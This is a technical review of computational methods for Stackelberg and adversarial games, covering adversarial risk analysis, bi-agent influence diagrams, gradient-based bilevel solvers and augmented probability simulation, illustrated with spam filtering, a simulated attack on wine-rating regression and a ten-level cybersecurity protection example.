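# David Ríos Insua and Roi Naveiro on computational methods for Stackelberg and adversarial games

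## The defender's problem and how to draw it

David Ríos Insua is a research professor at ICMAT, the mathematics institute of the Spanish National Research Council. Roi Naveiro is a professor of quantitative methods at CUNEF University in Madrid. With various co-authors, they study the problem of a defender who must commit to a protection before an intelligent opponent examines it and responds. A BBVA Foundation notice on their work gave cybersecurity as the typical case, in which firms install barriers and hackers search them for a way through.

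A spam filter has the same structure. The defender (always "she" in this literature) trains a filter and switches it on. The attacker ("he") sees which messages arrive and rewrites the rest. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) tested a crude attack on a standard filter by adding one word common in legitimate mail to each spam message. The share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19 to 50 per cent. A defender who had foreseen this attack might have trained a different filter.

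Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: one player moves first, and the other sees that move before responding. Write d for her defence, a for his attack and θ for the outcome, here whether the message gets through. Each player has a utility, u_D(d, θ) or u_A(a, θ), and each has probabilities for the outcome, p_D(θ|d, a) or p_A(θ|d, a). The two sets of probabilities may disagree. Averaging utility over outcomes gives his expected utility,

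ψ_A(d, a) = Σ_θ u_A(a, θ) p_A(θ|d, a),

and hers, ψ_D(d, a), in the same way, with integrals in place of sums when outcomes are continuous. He picks his best response to what he sees, and she picks the defence that does best once he has responded:

a*(d) = argmax_a ψ_A(d, a)

d* = argmax_d ψ_D(d, a*(d))

The defender faces a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. To score each defence she considers, she must first solve the problem it creates for the attacker. Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* that even extremely simple bilevel problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all of them quickly as they grow.

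### What the defender has to know

To solve the inner problem, the defender must know the attacker's utilities and probabilities, u_A and p_A. The attacker doesn't need to know her utilities, because he can see what she did. The assumption that she knows his judgements exactly is the common knowledge assumption in this game, and Ríos Insua and Naveiro reject it. An analyst learns a client's utilities and probabilities by questioning the client, but nobody can question the spammer, who has good reason to conceal what he wants and believes. This objection is as old as their method. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) listed common knowledge among the "strict and unrealistic assumptions" of game theory.

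Ekin and colleagues built a small example to show how much harm a wrong guess can do. An organisation chooses among ten levels of protection, numbered 0 to 9. From the lowest level to the highest, the cost rises from €0.05 million to €0.5 million, and the chance that an attack succeeds falls from 50 to 1 per cent. A successful attack destroys a business worth €7 million. The attacker nets €1.97 million if he succeeds and loses €0.53 million if he fails. He likes risk, and his utility for a net benefit of €c million is exp(e·c), where a larger e means he likes risk more.

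With e = 1, the attacker attacks at every defence level up to 7 but not at level 8, so the defender chooses level 8. The margin is small, since at level 8 the attacker's expected utility is about 0.92 if he attacks and 1 if he does nothing. Ekin and colleagues varied his utility and probabilities 10,000 times and solved the game again for each variation. Level 8 was the best defence in only 25 per cent of the runs, while level 9 was best in 42 per cent and level 7 in 16 per cent. In the worst case, the defender's loss from keeping level 8 was 42.5 per cent of the best attainable expected utility.

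Game theory has had an answer to unknown opponents since 1967, when John Harsanyi introduced types. A type τ is a full specification of a player's utility and probabilities. The attacker knows his own type and the defender does not, so she averages over the types with a prior distribution π:

d* = argmax_d Σ_τ ψ_D(d, a*(d, τ)) π(τ)

She no longer needs to know which attacker she faces. But in Harsanyi's general scheme both players hold the same prior over everybody's types, and each knows that the other holds it. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) also find this common prior unrealistic in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, a survey that Ríos Insua and Naveiro co-wrote. They note that in an auction with three bidders, two may well have different estimates of what the item is worth to the third, and will keep them to themselves. A mail provider and a spammer have even less reason to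 share a prior.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed dropping the shared prior and advising only one player. In 1982 Kadane and Larkey, and separately Raiffa, had already urged players to put probabilities on an opponent's actions and then maximise expected utility, but they gave no procedure for finding those probabilities. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) provides one. In the sequential game, it works as follows.

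1. The defender describes her uncertainty about the attacker's utility and probabilities with a distribution F over pairs (U_A, P_A). The capitals mark quantities that are random to her, though he knows them perfectly well.
2. She draws K pairs from F. Each draw is one complete attacker she might be facing.
3. For each draw k and each defence d, she solves his problem and records his best attack, a_k*(d).
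4. She counts. The share of draws in which the best attack against d is a gives her the attack forecast, p_D(a|d).
5. She chooses the defence that maximises Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) p_D(a|d).

In every draw, the attacker takes the action that is best for him, so the spread in the forecast comes entirely from what the defender doesn't know about him.

In the ten-level example, Ekin and colleagues made e equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, and replaced the attacker's success chances with distributions whose means were the old values. The recommendation moved from level 8 to level 9. This is because, on the example's figures, with the chance of success fixed at 5 per cent, attacking level 8 is worthwhile once e exceeds about 1.15, so the defender must expect a good share of possible attackers to try it. Level 9 deters nearly all of them for another €50,000. It also remained the best choice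 when Ekin and colleagues made her beliefs about the attacker's success chances far vaguer. This is one toy problem with ten defences and two possible attacks, and the improvement depends on F describing the attacker reasonably well.

ARA also multiplies the work. With 1,000 draws and ten defences, step 3 means solving 10,000 attacker's problems where the textbook game has ten.

### Reading a bi-agent influence diagram

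A bi-agent influence diagram (BAID) shows both players' problems on one graph. Squares are decisions, circles are uncertain events and hexagons are utilities. White nodes concern the defender, grey nodes the attacker, and striped nodes both. An arrow into a square means that whoever makes that decision already knows the value at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a circle or a hexagon means that the probability or utility there depends on the value at the tail.

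The diagram of the sequential defend-attack game has five nodes: a white square D, a grey square A, a striped circle Θ and one hexagon for each player. For the spam filter, the arrows mean the following:

| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D → A | The spammer has seen how the filter behaves when he writes his message |
| D → Θ and A → Θ | Filter and message together determine the chance of delivery |
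| D → u_D and Θ → u_D | Her utility depends on the filter she chose and on what gets through |
| A → u_A and Θ → u_A | His utility depends on the effort he made and on what gets through |

To advise the defender, the analyst splits the graph in two. The defender's diagram leaves out the attacker's hexagon and turns his square A into a circle, because the attack is an uncertain event to her. The arrow from D to A stays, but since it now ends in a circle, it means that the probability of each attack depends on her defence. She has to supply this probability, p_D(a|d).

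The second diagram shows the attacker's problem as the defender sees it. It omits her hexagon, keeps A as a square, and shows D as a choice he has already observed. She enters the random quantities U_A and P_A, solves the diagram for each draw, and uses the resulting forecast for the circle in her own diagram.

Small changes to the drawing give different games. If the defender has private information, the graph has an extra circle V with an arrow to D but none to A. Adding a second white square after the attack gives a defend-attack-defend game, in which the defender also decides how to limit the damage. According to Banks and colleagues, Sevillano and colleagues used that form in 2012 to advise a shipowner worried about pirates.

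### Several decisions on each side

Graphs with one decision per player are easy to solve by hand. Shachter showed in 1986 how to solve larger influence diagrams with a single decision-maker by removing their nodes one at a time, and named diagrams with several decision-makers as a major open problem. According to *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025), an algorithm from 2003 could find Nash equilibria (pairs of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone) in discrete problems, but only if common knowledge held. The algorithm that González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and Cano presented in *Adversarial risk analysis for bi-agent influence diagrams* (2019) does not require common knowledge. It supports one player through a sequence of decisions by both sides, including simultaneous and recurring decisions.

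The method combines adversarial risk analysis (ARA) with Shachter's node removals. To remove a circle, one averages expected utility over its possible values. To remove a square, one finds the best option for each state of information and keeps its utility. If an arrow between two circles points the wrong way, one reverses it with Bayes' rule.

In the defend-attack-defend game, the defender chooses d₁, the attacker chooses a, and the defender sees the outcome s before choosing d₂. Working backwards, she finds the best d₂ for every combination of d₁, a and s, then averages the results over s. To average over a, she needs the forecast p_D(a|d₁), which she gets from the attacker's diagram, where her later move d₂ is a chance node, drawn as a circle. For each draw of his utility and beliefs, she averages over d₂ and s, finds his best attack, and counts how often each attack comes up. These frequencies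 give her the forecast, which she uses in her own diagram to choose d₁. Longer games alternate between the two diagrams in the same way.

The method requires a "proper" BAID. The graph must have no cycles. Each player's own diagram must have a directed path that runs through all of that player's decisions and ends at the utility node. No directed path may connect two simultaneous decisions.

For discrete problems these removals are exact, but they can require storing large tables. If d₁, a and s have ten values each, the table of best second defences has 1,000 entries. Another round of attack, outcome and defence brings it to a million. González-Ortega and colleagues illustrated the algorithm on a schematic rather than operational problem of protecting critical infrastructure. No such table exists for continuous decisions, so the 2025 work replaces the exact removals with sampling.

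### Simultaneous moves and beliefs about beliefs

Removing the arrow from D to A means that the attacker must act without seeing the defence. He therefore needs a belief π_A(d) about which defence she chose, and he picks the attack a that maximises Σ_d ψ_A(d, a) π_A(d). The defender doesn't know that belief, so her distribution F has to cover it along with his utility and his probabilities for outcomes.

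The attacker's beliefs about the defender's move presumably reflect how he analyses her problem. To model that analysis, she needs a view of what he takes her utility and probabilities to be, and of what he thinks she expects from him. This last part raises the same question one level deeper, and nothing in the mathematics ends the regress.

Level-k reasoning, which Stahl and Wilson developed in the 1990s, ends the regress of each player modelling the other by assuming a fixed depth of reasoning. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player responds optimally to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Banks and colleagues work through a sealed-bid auction between Daphne, whom they advise, and Apollo. Daphne reasons at level 2, so she models Apollo as a level-1 player who assumes she bids a random fraction of what the item is worth to her.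 Under the example's assumptions, his chance of winning grows with the ninth power of his bid, and his best bid is 90 per cent of his own valuation. She thinks his valuation lies between $140 and $200, most likely near $170. She therefore forecasts a bid between $126 and $180, with a peak at $153, and chooses her best bid against that forecast.

*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* also stops at level 2. This choice has some empirical support. Banks and colleagues report from Stahl and Wilson's work that people rarely reason further outside highly structured games such as chess. It is less clear whether this holds for a criminal group or an intelligence service with months to plan. Going deeper also requires more judgements, because each further level replaces one direct judgement, about the attacker's belief about the defender's move, with three new ones about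 how he sees her. Banks and colleagues prefer to let the defender continue while she has real information, and then put a deliberately vague distribution on whatever remains.

### Is ARA a Bayesian game under another name?

A game theorist could object that nothing here is new, because the ARA defender averages over draws from F, which look very much like the types that Harsanyi's defender averages over.

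For the two-stage sequential game, the objection is correct about the computed answer, and Banks and colleagues derive the equivalence themselves. The types in Harsanyi's sum, Σ_τ ψ_D(d, a*(d, τ)) π(τ), can be grouped by the attack they choose. All types that answer d with the attack a contribute the same value, ψ_D(d, a), and their combined weight is the prior probability that a*(d, τ) = a. If each draw from F is treated as a type and F as the prior, that weight is p_D(a|d), and the sum becomes Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) p_D(a|d), which the ARA defender maximises. Her choice and each type's best response form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the solution concept of Harsanyi's games, in which every type of every player responds optimally to the others' strategies.

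They reply that the calculation uses the defender's own F, which the attacker need not share or even know about. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) makes the same distinction. In ARA the players' distributions may differ and stay private, and the analysis solves one player's problem without looking for an equilibrium among all of them. Banks and colleagues add that ARA gives the analyst a procedure for building the types and the prior, which a Bayesian game takes as given.

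The reply is sound, though in the sequential game it makes no difference to the recommendation. The attacker sees d before he moves, so he doesn't need a belief about the defender, and it doesn't matter whether they share one. When they move simultaneously, his belief does matter, and the two methods can give different recommendations. In the auction with two bidders, Daphne arrives at the equilibrium bid if she assumes that Apollo is looking for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. With three bidders, though, she may expect the third to bid high while thinking that Apollo expects him to bid low. ARA allows this combination of beliefs, which a common prior rules out.

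ARA also allows for an attacker who isn't looking for an equilibrium, or isn't maximising expected utility at all. The defender can assign a probability of one third each to an equilibrium-seeker, a level-0 opponent and a level-1 opponent, and average the three forecasts.

Published accounts differ on whether all this makes the defender's task easier. The 2019 auction paper calls ARA solutions relatively less difficult to find, even in complex problems, because only one player's problem needs solving. Banks and colleagues say that the mathematics can become as complex as that of game theory, and that every version of the method takes significant effort. The second view fits the procedure better, because the defender has to solve many attacker's problems and make many judgements. A bad F will also produce a bad forecast, however carefully she counts the draws. Ekin and colleagues therefore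 advise the defender to repeat the analysis with a range of plausible distributions for the attacker's utility and probabilities, and to check how much she could lose by keeping her original choice.

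## Gradient methods for games with a known attacker

Removing nodes from an influence diagram works when each player has a list of options. But a regression model's weights and an attacker's changes to its inputs can take any real values, so neither player's options can be listed. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) proposes two algorithms for this case. Both keep the common knowledge assumption, so the defender knows the attacker's utility exactly, and both leave out chance. The defence is a vector α of n real numbers, the attack is a vector β of m real numbers, and the defender's and attacker's utilities are u_D(α, β) and u_A(α, β).

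The defender could search for a good α by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that raises her utility fastest. To find that direction, she has to know how the attacker's best response β*(α) shifts when she changes α, and usually no formula for β*(α) exists. Naveiro and Ríos Insua replace the best response with the result of T steps of gradient ascent by the attacker:

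β_t = β_{t−1} + η ∂_β u_A(α, β_{t−1}), for t = 1, …, T, with β_0 = 0

Here ∂_β is the derivative with respect to β, and η is the step size. Each step is a smooth operation, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the defender's utility through all T of them:

du_D/dα = ∂_α u_D(α, β_T) + ∂_β u_D(α, β_T) · dβ_T/dα

The first term is the direct effect of changing the defence, and the second is the effect through the attacker's response. The defender uses the sum to take one step, and then the attacker's T steps start again from zero.

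The technique comes from Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*. They used it to tune hyperparameters, the settings (such as a learning rate) fixed before training a model. Training is a sequence of gradient steps, so they differentiated the model's final error through the whole training run. In the game, the defence replaces the hyperparameters and the attacker's optimisation replaces training.

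The application comes from Brückner and Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011). In their game, a learner publishes a model, and a data generator then alters the data the model will receive. They solved a special case in which the generator's loss is convex and the generator can change the features to any values. The generator's best change to each item is then a shift along the model's weight vector, which a single number can describe, so standard software can find a local optimum. Naveiro and Ríos Insua's algorithms don't need this structure.

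### Two ways to compute the derivative

The forward algorithm computes dβ_t/dα alongside the attack itself. Write Z_t for this derivative, a matrix with m rows and n columns. Differentiating the attacker's step gives

Z_t = Z_{t−1} + η [∂_α∂_β u_A + ∂²_β u_A · Z_{t−1}], with Z_0 = 0,

where the second derivatives are taken at β_{t−1}. After T steps, Z_T goes into the formula for du_D/dα.

The backward algorithm avoids this matrix. It first runs the attacker's T steps and stores every β_t. It then goes back along the stored path with a vector λ of m numbers, called the adjoint variable. At each point, −λ_t is the rate at which the defender's final utility would change if someone nudged β_t. The calculation starts with λ_T = −∂_β u_D(α, β_T) and g = ∂_α u_D(α, β_T). For t = T−1 down to 0, it makes two updates:

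g ← g − η λ_{t+1} ∂_α∂_β u_A(α, β_t)

λ_t = λ_{t+1} [I + η ∂²_β u_A(α, β_t)]

I is the identity matrix, and the final g is du_D/dα. The published pseudocode evaluates the second derivatives at β_{t+1}, but the chain rule requires β_t. The difference shrinks with the step size and disappears when the second derivatives are constant.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua derive the backward algorithm in continuous time with the adjoint method, a tool from optimal control. Suppose the attack follows dβ/dt = ∂_β u_A from time 0 to time T. Along that path, the integral of λ(t)·(dβ/dt − ∂_β u_A) is zero for any λ, so adding it to the defender's utility changes nothing. After differentiating with respect to α and integrating by parts, one can choose λ so that every term containing the unknown dβ/dα cancels. This requires dλ/dt = −λ ∂²_β u_A with λ(T) = −∂_β u_D, and what remains is

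du_D/dα = ∂_α u_D − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) ∂_α∂_β u_A dt.

Replacing the integral with a sum over small time steps gives the algorithm. Franceschi and colleagues had already derived the same backward recursion directly from the discrete steps, so the new parts are deriving it in continuous time and applying it to games.

### A game small enough to check by hand

Naveiro and Ríos Insua test both algorithms on a game with a known solution. In one dimension, the utilities are u_A = −3(β − α)² and u_D = −(7α + β²). The attacker does best by copying the defender, so β*(α) = α. The defender's utility is then −(7α + α²), which is highest at α = −3.5.

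When α = 1, the attacker's gradient is −6(β − 1). With η = 0.1 and T = 2, he moves β from 0 to 0.6 and then to 0.84.

- **Forward:** the rule for the derivative becomes Z_t = 0.4 Z_{t−1} + 0.6, which gives 0, 0.6, 0.84. The defender's gradient is −7 − 2 × 0.84 × 0.84 = −8.4112.
- **Backward:** λ_2 = 2 × 0.84 = 1.68 and g starts at −7. The first step back takes g to −7 − 0.1 × 1.68 × 6 = −8.008 and gives λ_1 = 1.68 × 0.4 = 0.672. The second takes g to −8.008 − 0.1 × 0.672 × 6 = −8.4112.

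The two methods agree because they apply the same chain rule in opposite orders. Neither gives the true gradient, which is −7 − 2α = −9, because after two steps the attacker has covered only 84 per cent of the distance to his best response.

This error also moves the solution. With T = 2, the defender maximises −(7α + 0.7056α²), chooses α ≈ −4.96 and expects a utility of 17.4. If the attacker responds fully, she gets only 10.1, whereas α = −3.5 would have given her 12.25. A longer inner loop soon removes the bias here. The solution is −3.57 with five steps and −3.5007 with ten. Naveiro and Ríos Insua used 40. In a game without a known solution, the defender can't measure the error this way, but she can increase T and check whether her solution changes.

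### Time and memory

Both algorithms rely on automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to every elementary operation in a program. Let τ be the time needed to evaluate the two utilities, and σ the memory needed to store one attack β_t, which consists of m numbers. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of a utility in time proportional to τ. It can also multiply a matrix of second derivatives by a vector in time proportional to τ, without building the matrix.

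The backward algorithm needs only one such vector at each step, so it takes O(Tτ) time, where O(·) means "grows in proportion to". It needs O(Tσ) memory because it stores the whole path. Naveiro and Ríos Insua give O(mTτ) time and O(σ) memory for the forward algorithm, but both of these figures need correcting.

The factor m in the time comes from building the attacker's full m-by-m matrix of second derivatives. The algorithm only needs the product of that matrix with each of the n columns of Z, so Franceschi and colleagues count time in proportion to the number of outer variables, here the defender's n. In the toy game, forward time grew linearly with dimension while backward time stayed roughly flat, but both players had the same number of variables, so the test can't separate the effect of m from that of n.

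The memory figure leaves out Z, which has m × n entries. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) includes Z in its comparison of the two modes. *A Stochastic Approach to Bi-Level Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta Learning* (2024) describes how computing Z one column at a time, repeating the attacker's path for each column, reduces memory to O(σ) again.

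| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | O(Tτ) | O(Tσ) |
| Backward, storing about √T points and recomputing the rest | O(Tτ), roughly doubled | O(√T σ) |
| Forward, all columns together | O(nTτ) | O(nσ) |
| Forward, one column at a time | O(nTτ) | O(σ) |

The backward algorithm is therefore the natural choice whenever the path fits in memory. The forward algorithm makes sense when the defender has few variables and the attacker's path is long. If it processes all columns together, it saves memory only when n is smaller than T.

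Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, also save memory by undoing the inner steps one by one during the backward pass, so they store only the information lost to rounding. This cut memory by a factor of 200 in one setting. Naveiro and Ríos Insua suggest a simpler version that accepts some numerical error. Shaban and colleagues go back through only the last K steps. If the inner problem curves strongly enough around its solution, the resulting error shrinks exponentially as K grows. This result doesn't justify stopping the attacker's ascent early, because it covers only the shortened backward pass.

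Another approach uses the fact that the attacker's gradient is zero at his best response. Differentiating that condition gives dβ*/dα directly, but requires solving a linear system involving the attacker's second derivatives. Naveiro dismissed this approach in a 2022 conference talk, *Scalable methods for solving games in Adversarial Machine Learning*, because inverting the matrix takes time proportional to m³, but the system can be solved without explicitly inverting it. Shaban and colleagues note that the conjugate gradient method solves the system approximately using only matrix-vector products, and that it is preferable to their own shortcut when the exact inner solution is available. The exact solution is rarely available in practice, and they found no comparable guarantee for an approximate one.

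### The wine experiment

In the main test in Naveiro and Ríos Insua, a wine brand rates wines automatically with a linear regression on 11 measured features. A competing brand hacks the system and alters the measurements to lower the ratings. The attack is simulated on data from 4,898 real white wines with quality scores from 0 to 10.

The learner chooses a weight vector w, and the attacker sees it. For each wine with features x, he picks altered features x′ that minimise

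c_d (w·x′ − 0)² + ‖x′ − x‖².

The zero is the rating the attacker wants, and the second term penalizes him for changing the measurements. The constant c_d, which Naveiro and Ríos Insua call a wine-specific cost, is the weight he puts on the rating, so a larger c_d means a stronger attack. They trained on 3,263 wines, so the attacker has 3,263 × 11 = 35,893 variables, while the learner has 11.

They compared the game-theoretic learner with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The attacker saw each model's weights and altered the test wines accordingly. With c_d near zero, he changed almost nothing and the two models coincided. As c_d rose, ridge regression's error grew while the game-theoretic model's error stayed almost constant. In a separate check, the learner's gradient descent converged within 150 outer steps from all 20 random starting points.

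Training took 131.6 seconds on average on an Intel Core i7 machine. It ran for 350 outer steps of about 0.38 seconds, each with 100 attacker steps inside it. The paper reports "2.66 seconds per outer epoch", but this is evidently the number of epochs per second, since 350 divided by 131.6 is 2.66.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua used the backward algorithm and called the forward one impractical because the attacker has so many variables. On the corrected count, the forward algorithm is feasible. It would take roughly 11 times as much work as the backward one, but it would need 11 derivative columns, or about 395,000 numbers, while the backward one stores a path of about 3.6 million.

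The inner loop may also have been a little short. With the reported step size of 0.01 and a weak attack, each step removes about 2 per cent of the attacker's remaining distance from his best response, so about 13 per cent of the initial distance is left after 100 steps. The effect on the learner's weights depends on where the attack started, and the paper doesn't report a run with a larger T.

### How hard is this game?

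Naveiro and Ríos Insua wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier numerical technique could handle continuous decision spaces this large in reasonable time. The wine game is weak evidence for that, because its structure makes it much easier than the number of variables suggests. The attacker's problem splits into 3,263 separate problems, one per wine, and each has an exact solution. After the best attack, the model's prediction for a wine is

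w·x / (1 + c_d‖w‖²).

Substituting this into the learner's cost removes the attacker altogether and leaves an ordinary minimisation over 11 weights.

*Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), uses this structure to solve a nearly identical game, with squared losses, one common attack strength and no penalty on the learner's weights. It sets s = c_d‖w‖² and replaces w with p = 2√c_d · w/(1 + s) and q = (s − 1)/(s + 1). The attacked predictions are linear in p and q, and ‖p‖² + q² always equals 1, so the game becomes a least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere. Known methods can find its global optimum, whereas gradient descent guarantees at most a local one. In tests on data including 1,599 red wines, the approach matched the answers of a slower exact solver almost perfectly.

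Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve the same spherical problem by alternating between solving a linear system and projecting onto the sphere. They factorise the system's matrix once and reuse it. On synthetic data with 15,000 items and 30,000 features, where nearly all the feature values were zero, their method took 0.68 seconds. The solver used by Wang and colleagues took 1.35 seconds, and an older exact method took 342 seconds. Wang and colleagues' solver was faster when there were many more items than features. With 90,000 items, it took 2.8 seconds and the new method took 9.0.

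For linear regression with squared losses, a defender should use one of these solvers. The solvers don't handle other losses or nonlinear models, which Wei and colleagues leave for future work. The gradient algorithms can be applied to those cases, and a game with one of them would have been a better test of the algorithms.

### Where the assumptions fail

Naveiro and Ríos Insua state that the attacker's steps converge to his best response under certain conditions, citing earlier results by the computer scientist Léon Bottou instead of giving their own proof. The conditions include a unique best response to every defence and a positive inner product of β − β*(α) and the gradient ∂_β u_A. The second condition has the wrong sign for an attacker who maximises his objective, and would suit one who minimises it. In the toy game the product is −6(β − α)², which is negative everywhere except at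 the solution, yet the method converges.

Reversing the sign doesn't fully repair the result, because the conditions don't limit the step size. In the toy game, each step multiplies the attacker's distance from his best response by 1 − 6η. With η = 0.1 the distance shrinks quickly, but above η = 1/3 it grows at every step.

The uniqueness assumption is more restrictive. Suppose the attacker's utility is −(β² − 1)², which is maximized at both β = 1 and β = −1. Its gradient is zero at the prescribed starting point, β = 0, so the simulated attacker never moves. The defender then prepares for β = 0, an attack that no rational opponent would choose.

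When the attacker has several equally good responses, the defender can plan for the worst of them. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) do this in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, without assuming that the attacker has a unique best response or a convex problem. Their attacker chooses the parameters of a distribution that generates messages, so his decision is continuous even though each message is a list of words present or absent. Both players' objectives must still be twice differentiable. On spam and fake reviews, their classifier predicted later data better than Brückner and Scheffer's model.

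Planning for the worst can lower the defender's average payoff if the attacker picks among his best responses at random. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* with a leader facing two followers, who settle on one of three equilibria with equal probability. Depending on the equilibrium, the leader's first strategy yields C, 0 or −C, the second always yields 0, and the third yields C − ε, C − ε or −ε, for a tiny ε. An optimistic leader picks the first strategy and a pessimistic leader the second, and both average zero. The third averages about two-thirds of C, and C can be arbitrarily large. Their algorithm therefore samples an equilibrium and differentiates through it, which requires a model of how the followers choose.

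Gradient methods also need decisions that can change by small amounts. In the earlier example with ten protection levels, the attacker either attacks or doesn't, so his best response jumps from one to the other. Amin, Singh and Wellman smooth this kind of response in *Gradient Methods for Stackelberg Security Games*. Their attacker chooses among a finite set of targets, with probabilities that rise smoothly with his expected utility. The defender adjusts the probabilities with which she assigns guards, so her decision is smooth too. The smoothing changes the game, but it also allows for an attacker who sometimes makes mistakes.

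### When the defender doesn't know the attacker

The learner in the wine experiment knew c_d exactly, and Naveiro and Ríos Insua did not test what happens when she has the wrong value. Under the formula for the attacked prediction, the attack halves every prediction if c_d‖w‖² = 1. A learner who expects this attack needs weights that give twice the correct rating on untouched data, so she overrates every wine if no attack comes.

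Naveiro and Ríos Insua named Bayesian Stackelberg games, in which the defender has a prior over attacker types, as a next step, and adversarial risk analysis as the ultimate goal. Three years later, Naveiro's slides still listed both under future work, along with games whose outcomes are uncertain. The obvious extension is to draw many attackers and average the defender's gradient over them. With 1,000 draws at every outer step, the wine experiment would take about 37 hours on the same machine. Drawing a few new attackers at each step would be much faster, though the gradient would be noisier.

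Amin and colleagues had already done something similar for security games. At each step, their algorithm samples an attacker type, a defence and a target, and uses the sample to estimate the gradient. The computation per step doesn't depend on the number of types, which can be infinite. In *Riemannian Manifold Learning for Stackelberg Games with Neural Flow Representations*, Liu, Rasul and colleagues (2025) let the leader learn uncertain payoffs by playing the game repeatedly. Their method assumes that a neural network can map both players' actions onto a sphere where rewards are linear. It also needs many rounds against the same kind of opponent, which is a problem if early losses could put the defender out of action.

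## Augmented probability simulation when the attacker is uncertain

The gradient algorithms need a known attacker and utilities that change smoothly. Sampling can do without both. In 1999, Bielza, Müller and Ríos Insua proposed augmented probability simulation (APS) for a single decision-maker with no opponent. She would normally list her options, simulate outcomes for each, and pick the option with the highest average utility. APS treats the decision as random too, and samples decisions and outcomes together from

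π(d, θ) ∝ u(d, θ) p(θ|d),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Adding up over the outcomes gives the share of samples in which each decision appears:

π(d) ∝ Σ_θ u(d, θ) p(θ|d) = ψ(d).

Each decision turns up in proportion to its expected utility, so the most frequent decision (the mode) is the best one.

Frequencies can't be negative, so the utilities must be positive. Adding a large enough constant to every utility makes them all positive without changing which decision is best, but it makes the best decision harder to spot. Two decisions with expected utilities of 2 and 1 appear in 67 and 33 per cent of samples. After adding 10 to both, the shares are 52 and 48 per cent.

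Sampling from π directly would require ψ, which is what the analyst wants to find. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this with a random walk whose long-run frequencies match π. From the current pair (d, θ), the walk proposes another decision d̃ and simulates an outcome θ̃ from p(θ|d̃). It moves to the new pair with probability min{1, R} and otherwise stays put, where

R = [u(d̃, θ̃) p(θ̃|d̃)] / [u(d, θ) p(θ|d)] × [p(θ|d) / p(θ̃|d̃)] = u(d̃, θ̃) / u(d, θ).

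The first factor compares the two pairs under π. The second corrects for the simulator proposing likely outcomes more often. The probabilities cancel, as long as a proposal from d to d̃ is as likely as the reverse. The analyst therefore needs a utility function and a program that simulates outcomes, but no formula for their probabilities.

### An attacker inside the random walk

Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2023) put a second random walk inside the first in *Augmented probability simulation methods for sequential games*, the journal version of the work with the ten protection levels. When the defender is uncertain about the attacker, each step goes as follows.

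1. Propose a defence d̃.
2. Draw one attacker from the defender's distribution F.
3. Run APS on this attacker's problem, with d̃ fixed, and take his most frequent attack ã.
4. Simulate an outcome θ̃ from the defender's own probabilities, p_D(θ|d̃, ã).
5. Accept the new defence, attack and outcome together with probability min{1, u_D(d̃, θ̃)/u_D(d, θ)}.

Steps 2 and 3 produce one draw from the attack forecast p_D(a|d̃), so the defender never has to tabulate the forecast. After discarding the early iterations, she chooses the defence that appears most often in the rest.

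In the example with ten levels, the defender moved from level 8 to level 9 once she was unsure of the attacker's taste for risk, e, because he attacks level 8 if e is above about 1.15. Under her beliefs about e, and with his chance of success held at 5 per cent, the probability that he attacks level 8 is roughly 42 per cent.

A much smaller chance of an attack would be enough to make level 9 the better choice. An attack at level 8 costs the defender €0.35 million on average, and level 9 costs €0.05 million more than level 8. If she cared only about average cost, she would switch to level 9 once the chance of an attack passed 14 per cent. Because she is risk averse, about 3 per cent is enough.

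By the same arithmetic, level 8 is best only when e lies between about 0.66 and 1.15, a quarter of e's range, which is why it was best in only 25 per cent of the runs in the earlier sensitivity test. The test therefore mostly measured the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's taste for risk. When she takes this uncertainty into account, APS gives the same recommendation as plain Monte Carlo.

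### Sharpening a flat peak

When two options have nearly equal expected utilities, the attacker's random walk visits them nearly equally often. At level 8 with e = 1, attacking has an expected utility of 0.918 and doing nothing has 1, so the walk would spend 48 per cent of its time on attacking and 52 per cent on doing nothing. Attacking would be the more frequent option in about 30 per cent of samples of 100 independent draws. Each such error would enter the forecast as an attacker who prefers to attack, and the defender couldn't distinguish it from her uncertainty about him.

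Ekin and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling from a power of the expected utility, a technique from Müller's earlier work. For each proposed decision, the walk simulates H outcomes instead of one, and the acceptance ratio becomes the product of H utility ratios. Decisions appear in proportion to ψ(d)^H. With H = 20, the attacker at level 8 would spend only 15 per cent of his time on the wrong option. The analyst can also raise H gradually so that the walk explores widely before it settles.

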